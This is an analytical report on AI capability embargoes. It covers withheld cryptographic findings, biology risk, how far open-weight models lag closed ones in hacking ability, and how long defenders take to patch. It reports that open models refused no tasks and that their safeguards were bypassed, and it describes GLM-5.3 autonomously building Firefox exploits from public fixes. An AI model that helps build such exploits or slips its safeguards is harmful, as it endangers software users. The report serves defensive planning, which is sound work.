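Outsiders can't check whether the discovery is as serious as it sounds, because the statement doesn't name any algorithms. The best public evidence is that the companies have moved up the deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography. They had planned to finish several years from now and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, an expensive change they probably wouldn't make unless they believed the discovery was serious.

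Less urgent results have been published openly. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other worked on a cut-down version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so nobody needed time to replace anything.

A remedy for the December findings exists, because NIST's new standards don't share the weaknesses. But installing it is slow. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, set these US deadlines:

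| Who | What has to use post-quantum cryptography | By the end of |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A pilot on some of its own systems | 2027 |
| Federal agencies | Key establishment (how two computers agree on a secret key) on their most important systems | 2030 |
| Government contractors, under a rule still to be proposed | Whatever NIST's federal standards cover | 2030 |
| Federal agencies | Digital signatures (which prove that a message or program is genuine) on their most important systems | 2031 |

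The agency deadlines exclude classified and military systems, which have their own rules. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the transition takes so long. The change has to reach network protocols, software libraries, specialised hardware, the infrastructure that issues digital certificates, and then every application that depends on them.

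Open-weight models have lately been months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so a substitute could plausibly appear long before these deadlines. Two companies also found weaknesses independently within a few months of each other, and a third could do the same. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The restriction will probably fail before most systems have migrated, but it can still protect those that migrate first, so the order of migration matters more than the total time it takes. NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch and to start with high-risk and critical systems.

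Even a finished migration can't protect messages that used a weak encryption method if adversaries have already recorded them. The executive order warns that adversaries may be collecting encrypted data now to decrypt it later.

Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the secrecy causes panic, and that a rushed migration will cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. NIST announced that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but Soghoian points out that the announcement seems to refer to lattice research Anthropic had already published, not to the withheld findings.

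There is a decent case for withholding the details here. A software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but switching to post-quantum cryptography is the right response whichever older method is weak, so defenders can start without knowing. They do need to know what to replace first, though, and official advice on that gives clues to the weakness. Soghoian recounts how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged that the hidden attack might work on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Nobody has confirmed this. The inference took days, and was the same sort of guess that ended the embargo on Dirty Frag.

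According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' cryptography research and wanted a "first look" at any future findings. Such a halt would delay the discovery of further weaknesses by American companies without slowing anyone else, so defenders would have less warning. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, because the world was already replacing its encryption and could test the new methods before relying on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). That would not hold if AI could break the replacements too.

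### Biology: no patch to install

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain and use biological weapons. *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025) treated this as the moment when AI could no longer be assumed too weak to be dangerous. Adler, who had led dangerous capability testing at OpenAI, also acknowledged that the alarm might be wrong, because few people want to cause a pandemic and getting laboratory materials may be a bigger obstacle than knowing what to do with them.

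Since then models have become very good at written tests. One of the most demanding, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks about practical problems in virology. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2026 SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped create the test, found that a then-unreleased model outscored every expert in the comparison. Epoch AI considers this test substantially more informative than some of the multiple-choice tests AI companies also use. But no written test shows that a novice could carry out the work, and the evidence from real laboratories is mixed. The first test is therefore harder to settle here than for software, where a working exploit is sufficient proof.

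Although there is no equivalent of a patch, a delay of a few months could give society time to put some partial protections in place.

The quickest defense is to screen DNA orders. Companies that make DNA on request can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who is ordering. This makes it harder to get the physical DNA, which a chatbot can't supply. Members of an industry consortium have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. A company that doesn't yet screen could probably start within months. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check, and getting every supplier in every country to screen would require new laws and take several years.

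Systems that detect outbreaks earlier take longer to build. Sequencing the genetic material in wastewater can reveal an outbreak before hospitals notice it. The United States began a national wastewater programme in September 2020 and took years to extend it across the country. The programme tests mainly for diseases that health officials already know about.

Vaccines and drugs are slower still. In 2020, the United States authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine eleven months after the virus's genome was published, with years of earlier research and huge public spending to build on. CEPI, an international vaccine fund, aims to cut this to 100 days. Governments can stockpile vaccines against known threats such as smallpox, but not against unknown pathogens. They could buy masks and respirators, which work against many airborne diseases, within months.

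A restriction of 6 to 12 months would therefore allow time only for better screening by willing companies and larger stocks of protective equipment. Anyone who wants to end it on a fixed date has to explain what will be safer by then. In software, maintainers will have fixed many flaws. In biology, most of the protection would still be missing, and a single successful attack could kill an enormous number of people. This is the main argument against giving biological restrictions a fixed end date. They would instead continue until screening, detection and countermeasures reached a stated level, and might be permanent.

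The counterargument is that restrictions stop working once an open-weight model catches up. Adler noted that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model four months after OpenAI previewed it, and expected the same to happen with biological skills.

A test of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, suggests that this has largely happened. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or a weapon. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. Since GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind Opus 4.7, it is probably well past Opus 4 in capability, the model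 that first prompted Anthropic's safeguards.

Making GLM-5.2 refuse more requests would have helped only to a limited extent, because people who host the model themselves can bypass its refusals, according to an assessment by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

SaferAI's result makes the reply strong as a claim about how much protection a restriction gives, but the reply is a much weaker reason to lift one. When a developer ends a restriction on hacking skills, thousands of maintainers get a tool they need. Ending a restriction on biological skills would help far fewer defenders, and the developer can give vaccine researchers access individually. The restriction also still hinders would-be attackers who would use the most convenient chatbot and wouldn't know how to run a large model themselves. That benefit is modest, but keeping the restriction does little harm as long as legitimate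 biologists can get approval easily.

Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues for openness on the grounds that a system that stops one attack can then fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the argument overstated, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Even if Delangue is right about hacking, his argument applies poorly to biology, because software defences cost almost nothing to copy, while somebody has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine and get it to a patient.

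Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is one safeguard that could survive the release of weights. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the nonprofit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several models from scratch on data without text on dual-use biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

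The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters against 320 billion for GLM-5.3, and a larger model may work out more of what the filter removed. Filtering depends on the open-weight model's developer choosing to do it, and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

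## Estimating how soon open-weight models will catch up

Before restricting a model's hacking skills, a developer has to estimate when an open-weight model will roughly match them. Developers usually base this estimate on how long open-weight models took to catch up in the past. Estimates of that lag range from about two months to ten, and much of the variation comes from differences in how people calculate it.

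### How to compute a lag

Researchers can estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did as well, and measuring the time between their releases. In June 2026, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of British hacking tasks. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, so the newsletter Import AI (2026) put the lag at 4.3 months.

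Using that figure as a forecast also depends on two questionable assumptions: that the next catch-up will take about as long as the last one, and that the test measures the ability that worries the developer.

### Measurements of hacking ability

The most detailed measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by AISI, a British institute. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that usually need ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model from five months earlier.

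AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been the best model at hacking even when it was new.

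AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. That range understates V4-Pro's lag on the network, which must have been more than seven months. AISI gives the network less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job.

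The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before Moonshot published the weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

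K3 did much worse at writing exploits. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards taking over the program. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never ran code of its choice. The best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The two institutes didn't convert these results into months, but the results show that in late July, more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best open-weight model was still well short of the leading closed ones at the skill Anthropic had worried about most. Uren (2026) was therefore too early in declaring the argument over in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

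By October, the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months before. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, so on a strict reading GLM-5.3 hadn't caught up with it. By then the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

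Moonshot announced an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

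| Range | What the attacker faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus on every machine; the attacker starts inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Patched machines; the attacker starts outside, with one vulnerable website to aim at | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none, but did about as well on average |
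| Zero Energy | A hardened network with no known way in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Its ranges still have no human defenders, and the models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. This time AISI also didn't test exploit writing, which had been K3's weakest skill.

### Measurements of general ability

The lag is shorter on general tests. In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, with a gap in score about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

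*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published it on 1 December, so nearly all of the threat to how long an American restriction would last comes from Chinese developers.

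### Why the figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. AISI counted to the release of the open model. For hacking, Epoch AI counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 was released. The table shows the lag to each possible end date, calculated from the models' release dates.

| Open model, test and closed match | Months to announcement | Months to public weights | Months to the published estimate |
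|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's hacking index (between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) | 4 to 5 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's ranges (Mythos 5) | 4.5 | 5 | 6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's general index (Fable 5.1) | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3 |

Measured the same way, the two hacking estimates nearly agree. The middle column matters most for a capability embargo, because Moonshot could still log requests and cut customers off between announcing K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights. The last column measures how far behind the open models are today, so it grows by a day every day until the next release.

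The choice of which ability to measure makes a bigger difference. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index when it came out, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 53. But on Zero Energy, Kimi failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A planner who relied on the general score would have thought that open models had already caught up.

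The reason open-weight models lag further behind in hacking isn't settled. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot distilled K3, training it partly on the outputs of stronger models. That would fit the longer lag, because closed models block many hacking requests and so produce few exploits for a rival to copy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, also thought K3 "somewhat distilled" and probably weaker in practice than its benchmarks suggested. But hacking isn't the only skill with a long lag, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

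Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, as GLM-5.2 did, because a mistake at one step can block all the later ones. Real attacks are long, so the lag measured on the cyber ranges is probably more relevant, even though AISI trusts that figure less.

Getting the best out of a model also takes work on instructions, tools and settings. AISI did no special tuning in July, so it thinks it slightly underestimated the open models. A criminal group with months to spend could do better than the testers did. Anyone can also train an open model further, which may improve it a great deal. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that Z.ai raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3 in about two months, without changing the underlying base model. Estimating the lag from GLM-5.2's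 release therefore understated what someone with enough computing power could soon get out of the same base model.

Small samples have the opposite effect and make the lag look shorter than it is. If an attack succeeds 3 times in 10, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so testers will often miss a real difference between two models and call them comparable. AISI acknowledges that it could have missed modest differences on its December ranges, with 10 to 12 attempts each.

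### What a lag leaves out

An attacker who learns to get round a closed model's safeguards can use that model long before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. Anthropic's lead over every rival therefore lasted about two weeks, though the period in which nobody could get such a model without safeguards lasted longer.

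Theft of the weights has no typical lag at all, and the developer may not notice it.

The measured lags may already reflect distillation by the companies that produce open models. A capability embargo should slow distillation, because rivals have fewer outputs to learn from when only vetted partners can use the model. If the developer later sells a version to everyone, this effect remains only for the abilities that version blocks.

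A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much a model can improve in a month. thezvi wrote of K3 that the gap was shorter than before, but "the months are denser now". In July AISI warned that its lag estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. K3.1 Pro has since repeated it on AISI's ranges. Open models already have another jump to match. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

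Then there is price, on which open models have often been ahead. In July, AISI compared the cost of a full-length run on its ranges at the developers' advertised prices:

| Model | Cost of one run (100 million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

For attackers who can try many targets, a slightly worse model at a seventieth of the price may be the better tool. That price advantage may not last. K3.1 Pro costs as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, although each successful run on AISI's Doing Life Advanced still cost only about $42. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 build working Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each.

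Few people can run these models at home. K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters and needs a rack of specialised hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That lag is a better guide to when an amateur could run a model this capable privately, but a gang with money can rent the hardware for the larger ones on the day the weights come out.

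### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

The developers of open-weight models can lengthen the lag themselves, and Moonshot tried to. The company left material related to cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

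| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Open models doubled their scores within months that year, so the loss probably amounts to a few weeks of delay at most. The cuts also did not reduce the capability an attacker could download, since DeepSeek's model already scored higher on this test than the trimmed one. Trimming would lengthen the lag only if nearly all the leading open developers did it.

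The cuts may also be easy to undo. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training on top, so Moonshot can only have removed material from the added part. Anyone with enough computing power and a collection of hacking exercises could train some of it back in, though that takes far more work than writing a chat prompt, and most criminals won't do it. Moonshot also didn't train the model to refuse. AISI ran it as Moonshot offered it to customers, and it refused none of the tasks.

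Still, Moonshot, an open-weight developer, measured how dangerous its model was, gave up some performance and published how much it lost. If American and Chinese companies ever agree on limits for open releases, a test like Moonshot's would be one way to check compliance. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) linked the decision to growing fears about AI-powered attacks.

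Chip controls could lengthen the lag by much more. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chinese developers partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

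Planning on a lag twice as long would be rash, though. Moonshot has an interest in describing the rule as crippling, and the sources were describing a total loss of access, which licences may not cause. Enforcement is also uncertain: in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Most important, the largest recent gains in open models' hacking ability came from further training on existing base models, which takes computing power but doesn't require training a new base. The rule will probably affect the next generation of base models, so any effect on the lag may not be visible until well into 2027.

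### How Anthropic's forecast has done

In June 2026, Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That period has not ended, but most of the evidence needed to judge the forecast is already available.

OpenAI arguably had such a model before Anthropic made the prediction. Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers called comparable on 29 September. Lambert (2026), who had thought the warnings about open models exaggerated, agreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold. Moonshot joined them in the autumn, and judging by Moonshot's test, DeepSeek probably did too. Four companies may not be "many", but the number could well grow by June. Anthropic's warning that such models might come without safeguards has already come true. K3.1 Pro refused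 nothing, and GLM-5.3's safeguards were easy to bypass.

Anthropic, however, overestimated the time until the event that matters most to defenders, the first comparable open-weight release. Its forecast amounts to 8 to 14 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after about 5 months, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's after 7. An organisation that used the early end of the forecast as its deadline would have been one to three months late.

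Anthropic was forecasting when many companies would have a model "like Mythos", and the first would get there sooner. It also never defined what counted as such a model. By Epoch AI's scores, GLM-5.3 was still slightly worse than Mythos Preview in October, which would make K3.1 Pro the first real match and the forecast only slightly too slow. The forecast's vagueness matters more than its error, because people can check a forecast that names a test and a score, and plan around it.

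### A range for planning

For hacking ability, a developer could reasonably plan on a comparable open-weight model becoming public four to seven months after the first outsiders get the closed model. The best guess is five or six months. AISI's estimates, the lags in Epoch AI's scores, measured to the release of weights, and the history of Mythos Preview all fall mostly within the four-to-seven-month range.

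These measurements are less independent than they look, because they cover a handful of models from three Chinese companies, nearly all from 2026, and testers often used the same benchmarks. The lag could well shrink to three months or less if hacking ability starts to follow general ability, or if somebody finds a cheap way to train it into a base model that is already public. It could also stretch to nine months or more if the chip rule works, or if the next closed jump depends on very large models that others can't afford to train. The shorter lag deserves more weight in planning because it would leave defenders with unfinished work.

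Open-weight models also catch up in steps, so a single release can close the gap. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October. A developer should therefore update its estimate after each major open-weight release, using tests of a long attack and of exploit writing as well as a general score. For GPT-6 Astra, which was available by October 2026, the range gives a catch-up date of roughly February to May 2027. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027.

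The range shouldn't be applied to biology or cryptography, because AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Nobody has published a comparable series of measurements for codebreaking. The models that found the December weaknesses aren't public, so outsiders can't compare open models with them.

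## Estimating how long defenders need

An open-weight lag of four to seven months gives defenders about half a year to find flaws and get fixes installed. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but getting people to install the fixes takes at least as long as it used to, and for some equipment it takes longer than the lag.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A patch protects users only after somebody has found the flaw, confirmed it's real, written and tested the patch, shipped it and installed it. Finding flaws is now the fast step. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

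Confirming a flaw usually means triggering it on purpose, and models have become good at that too. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview the fixes for 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It worked out how to trigger 14 of them, 13 within 40 minutes. But the fixes showed the model where to look. Maintainers start from strangers' reports, many of them wrong or duplicates, and somebody has to read them all. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* blames the backlog of reports for the closure of bug-reporting programmes such as curl's.

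Figures usually combine the time to write a fix with the time to test it. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws that Project Zero reported in 2021. Those vendors had a deadline, and Project Zero was sending them far fewer reports than it does now, so 52 days is probably optimistic for maintainers dealing with hundreds of reports at once. AI could shorten that time by writing more of the patches.

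When a fix ships depends on the vendor's release calendar. Microsoft publishes most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of the month, so a fix that just misses that date can wait up to five weeks for the next. Xiao and colleagues found a median wait of 19 days between Mozilla putting a Firefox fix in its public code and releasing it to users, among the fixes they studied. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week.

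### How quickly organisations patch

The best data on patch installation cover flaws that attackers have already used. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of them. Security teams have strong reason to patch listed flaws quickly, so they probably patch others more slowly.

Organisations aren't very quick to fix even these flaws. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that they completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports that the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11. According to the security company Zafran, organisations didn't fix 16% of the flaws at all, so they must have fixed the remaining 58% on only some machines.

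That large middle group helps explain why other figures look much better. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only 9 days from detecting a listed flaw to closing it. Abbasi works for Qualys, a company that scans corporate networks for flaws and supplied Verizon with data. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately. If a company patches 990 of its 1,000 laptops in a week, Qualys records 990 quick successes, while Verizon still doesn't count the flaw as fixed. Verizon's measure is more useful for judging whether an attacker can get into that company, since one unpatched laptop may be enough, and Qualys's is better for estimating what share of all machines a window can protect.

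Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) draws on more than a billion such records from over 10,000 organisations. Its curve for critical flaws in 2025 starts on the day CISA lists a flaw. For every 1,000 vulnerable machines, it works out like this:

| Days since listing | Machines without the patch | Machines patched per week since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 852 | (148 patched before the listing) |
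| 7 | 630 | 222 |
| 21 | 331 | about 150 |
| 90 | 119 | about 22 |

Half the machines have the patch after about two weeks. This median would be the same whether the last 119 machines took four months or ten years.

A mean includes every day each machine spends unpatched. On this curve, the average machine is unpatched for roughly 27 of the first 90 days. If the last 119 machines then stay unpatched for the rest of the year, the average rises to about 60 days, and those 119 account for nearly three quarters of all unpatched days. Qualys gives a mean of 21 days, probably because it leaves out machines that are still unpatched.

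The same problem affects another widely quoted mean. Analytics Drift cites the security company Edgescan for an average of 74 days to fix a flaw of high or critical severity. The article also states that large companies never fix 45% of the flaws in their systems. An average time to fix can't include flaws that were never fixed, so the 74 days presumably cover only the flaws that were.

People in the industry call the unpatched remainder the long tail. It includes forgotten servers, laptops that rarely connect to the company network, and machines that people are afraid to restart. Abbasi puts it at 9%, or about 47 million cases, counting each flaw on each machine as one case. For a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, about 15% of vulnerable systems still lacked the patch a year after disclosure.

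Greater effort has barely sped up patching. The number of listed flaws on machines in Qualys's data grew 7.7-fold in four years, partly because the data cover more organisations. Security teams closed more of them every year, but the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. At their best, organisations fix 30 to 40% in the first week. Verizon's analysts, quoted by the security company runZero (2026), suggest this might be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what people working through approvals and maintenance schedules can do. Qualys and runZero benefit from the idea of such a limit because they sell products that promise a way round it. But the first-week figure has hardly changed in years, and Verizon doesn't depend on selling patching tools.

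Nearly all of this data predates the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out. A large increase in patches could make the curve worse, but not evenly, because installation work depends on the number of updates rather than the number of flaws. A Firefox update with 200 fixes takes no longer to install than one with two. The extra work will fall mostly on organisations that run hundreds of different products, each with its own updates.

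### How quickly attackers arrive

Defenders used to have more time to patch vulnerabilities before attackers exploited them. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it. Xiao and colleagues report that in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days (vulnerabilities that had already been disclosed).

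Mandiant's average has since fallen below zero. It was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It was −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in the latest edition, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

The average time to exploitation can be negative because analysts count from the day the patch comes out, and some attackers exploit a flaw before then. Suppose attackers first use five flaws 60 days before the patch, 1 day before, 3 days after, 8 days after and 15 days after. The mean is −7 days, although defenders had the patch first in three of the five cases, and the median is 3 days. A single flaw exploited long before its patch can therefore shift the mean a long way. Attackers had used one of the Windows flaws in Qualys's report for 182 days before its disclosure, and adding that flaw to 25 others that averaged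 zero would lower the mean to −7 days.

A mean of −7 is therefore compatible with many attacks coming after the patch, though early attacks aren't rare. Of 52 listed flaws whose history Qualys knew in detail, attackers had used 26 before disclosure and 3 more on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the 52, the average organisation patched more slowly than attackers moved. Qualys warns that its sample may lean towards high-profile cases.

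All these figures leave out flaws that nobody attacked, which are the great majority. Qualys estimates that fewer than 1% of published flaws are confirmed threats that attackers can exploit remotely.

Faster patching also can't stop an attack that comes before the patch. To prevent such an attack, defenders have to find the flaw before the attacker does, and a capability embargo improves their chances. The negative average is therefore a reason to use the restricted time to search for flaws, even if installation stays slow.

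The website Zero Day Clock, created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, shows a more dramatic drop in the yearly median time from a flaw's publication to its earliest known exploit. Resilient Cyber gives the median as 771 days for 2018 and 84 for 2021. By 2026 it was about a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. Zero Day Clock counts any exploit that came before publication as zero days, so unlike Mandiant's average, its median can't go negative.

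The size of this fall is hard to trust. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) criticizes the site for not saying clearly what it counts as an exploit, which could be anything from a rough demonstration to a tool in active criminal use. Almost nobody was systematically tracking exploited flaws in 2018, so the record for the early years is patchy. Grouping flaws by year also appears to create a bias, because a flaw published in 2018 has had eight years to attract an exploit, while one published in early 2026 has had less than one. Only the quick exploits for recent flaws exist yet, so the latest medians would look short even if attackers hadn't sped up. Mandiant's series also falls, so the direction is probably right, but the claim that defenders once had two years is too unreliable to plan around.

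### Attacks built from public fixes

Mozilla puts security fixes in Firefox's public code before it ships them to users. It describes them as ordinary improvements so that they don't stand out, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users. Until recently, few attackers had the skill to use it.

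In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment on whether an open-weight model could do the work instead. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) summarise it in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. To imitate an unsophisticated hacker, the team gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever information was public on the day Mozilla released that version. They told it to look for fixes that users didn't have yet and left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker.

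GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. It cost about $1,000 in computing each time, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have used such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. No provider's safeguards stopped the model, although the researchers had framed the task as a security exercise. In RAND's 2017 study of secret exploits, skilled specialists took a median of 22 days to build one.

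The result has some important limits:

- The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to do some of that too, though only once.
- A fix alone wasn't enough against the most recent versions. GLM-5.3 also needed a separate flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so the same attack should now be harder. These successes also shared a flaw, which makes six out of six less impressive than six independent wins.
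- The same approach failed against Chrome, on which the researchers spent about another $100,000.

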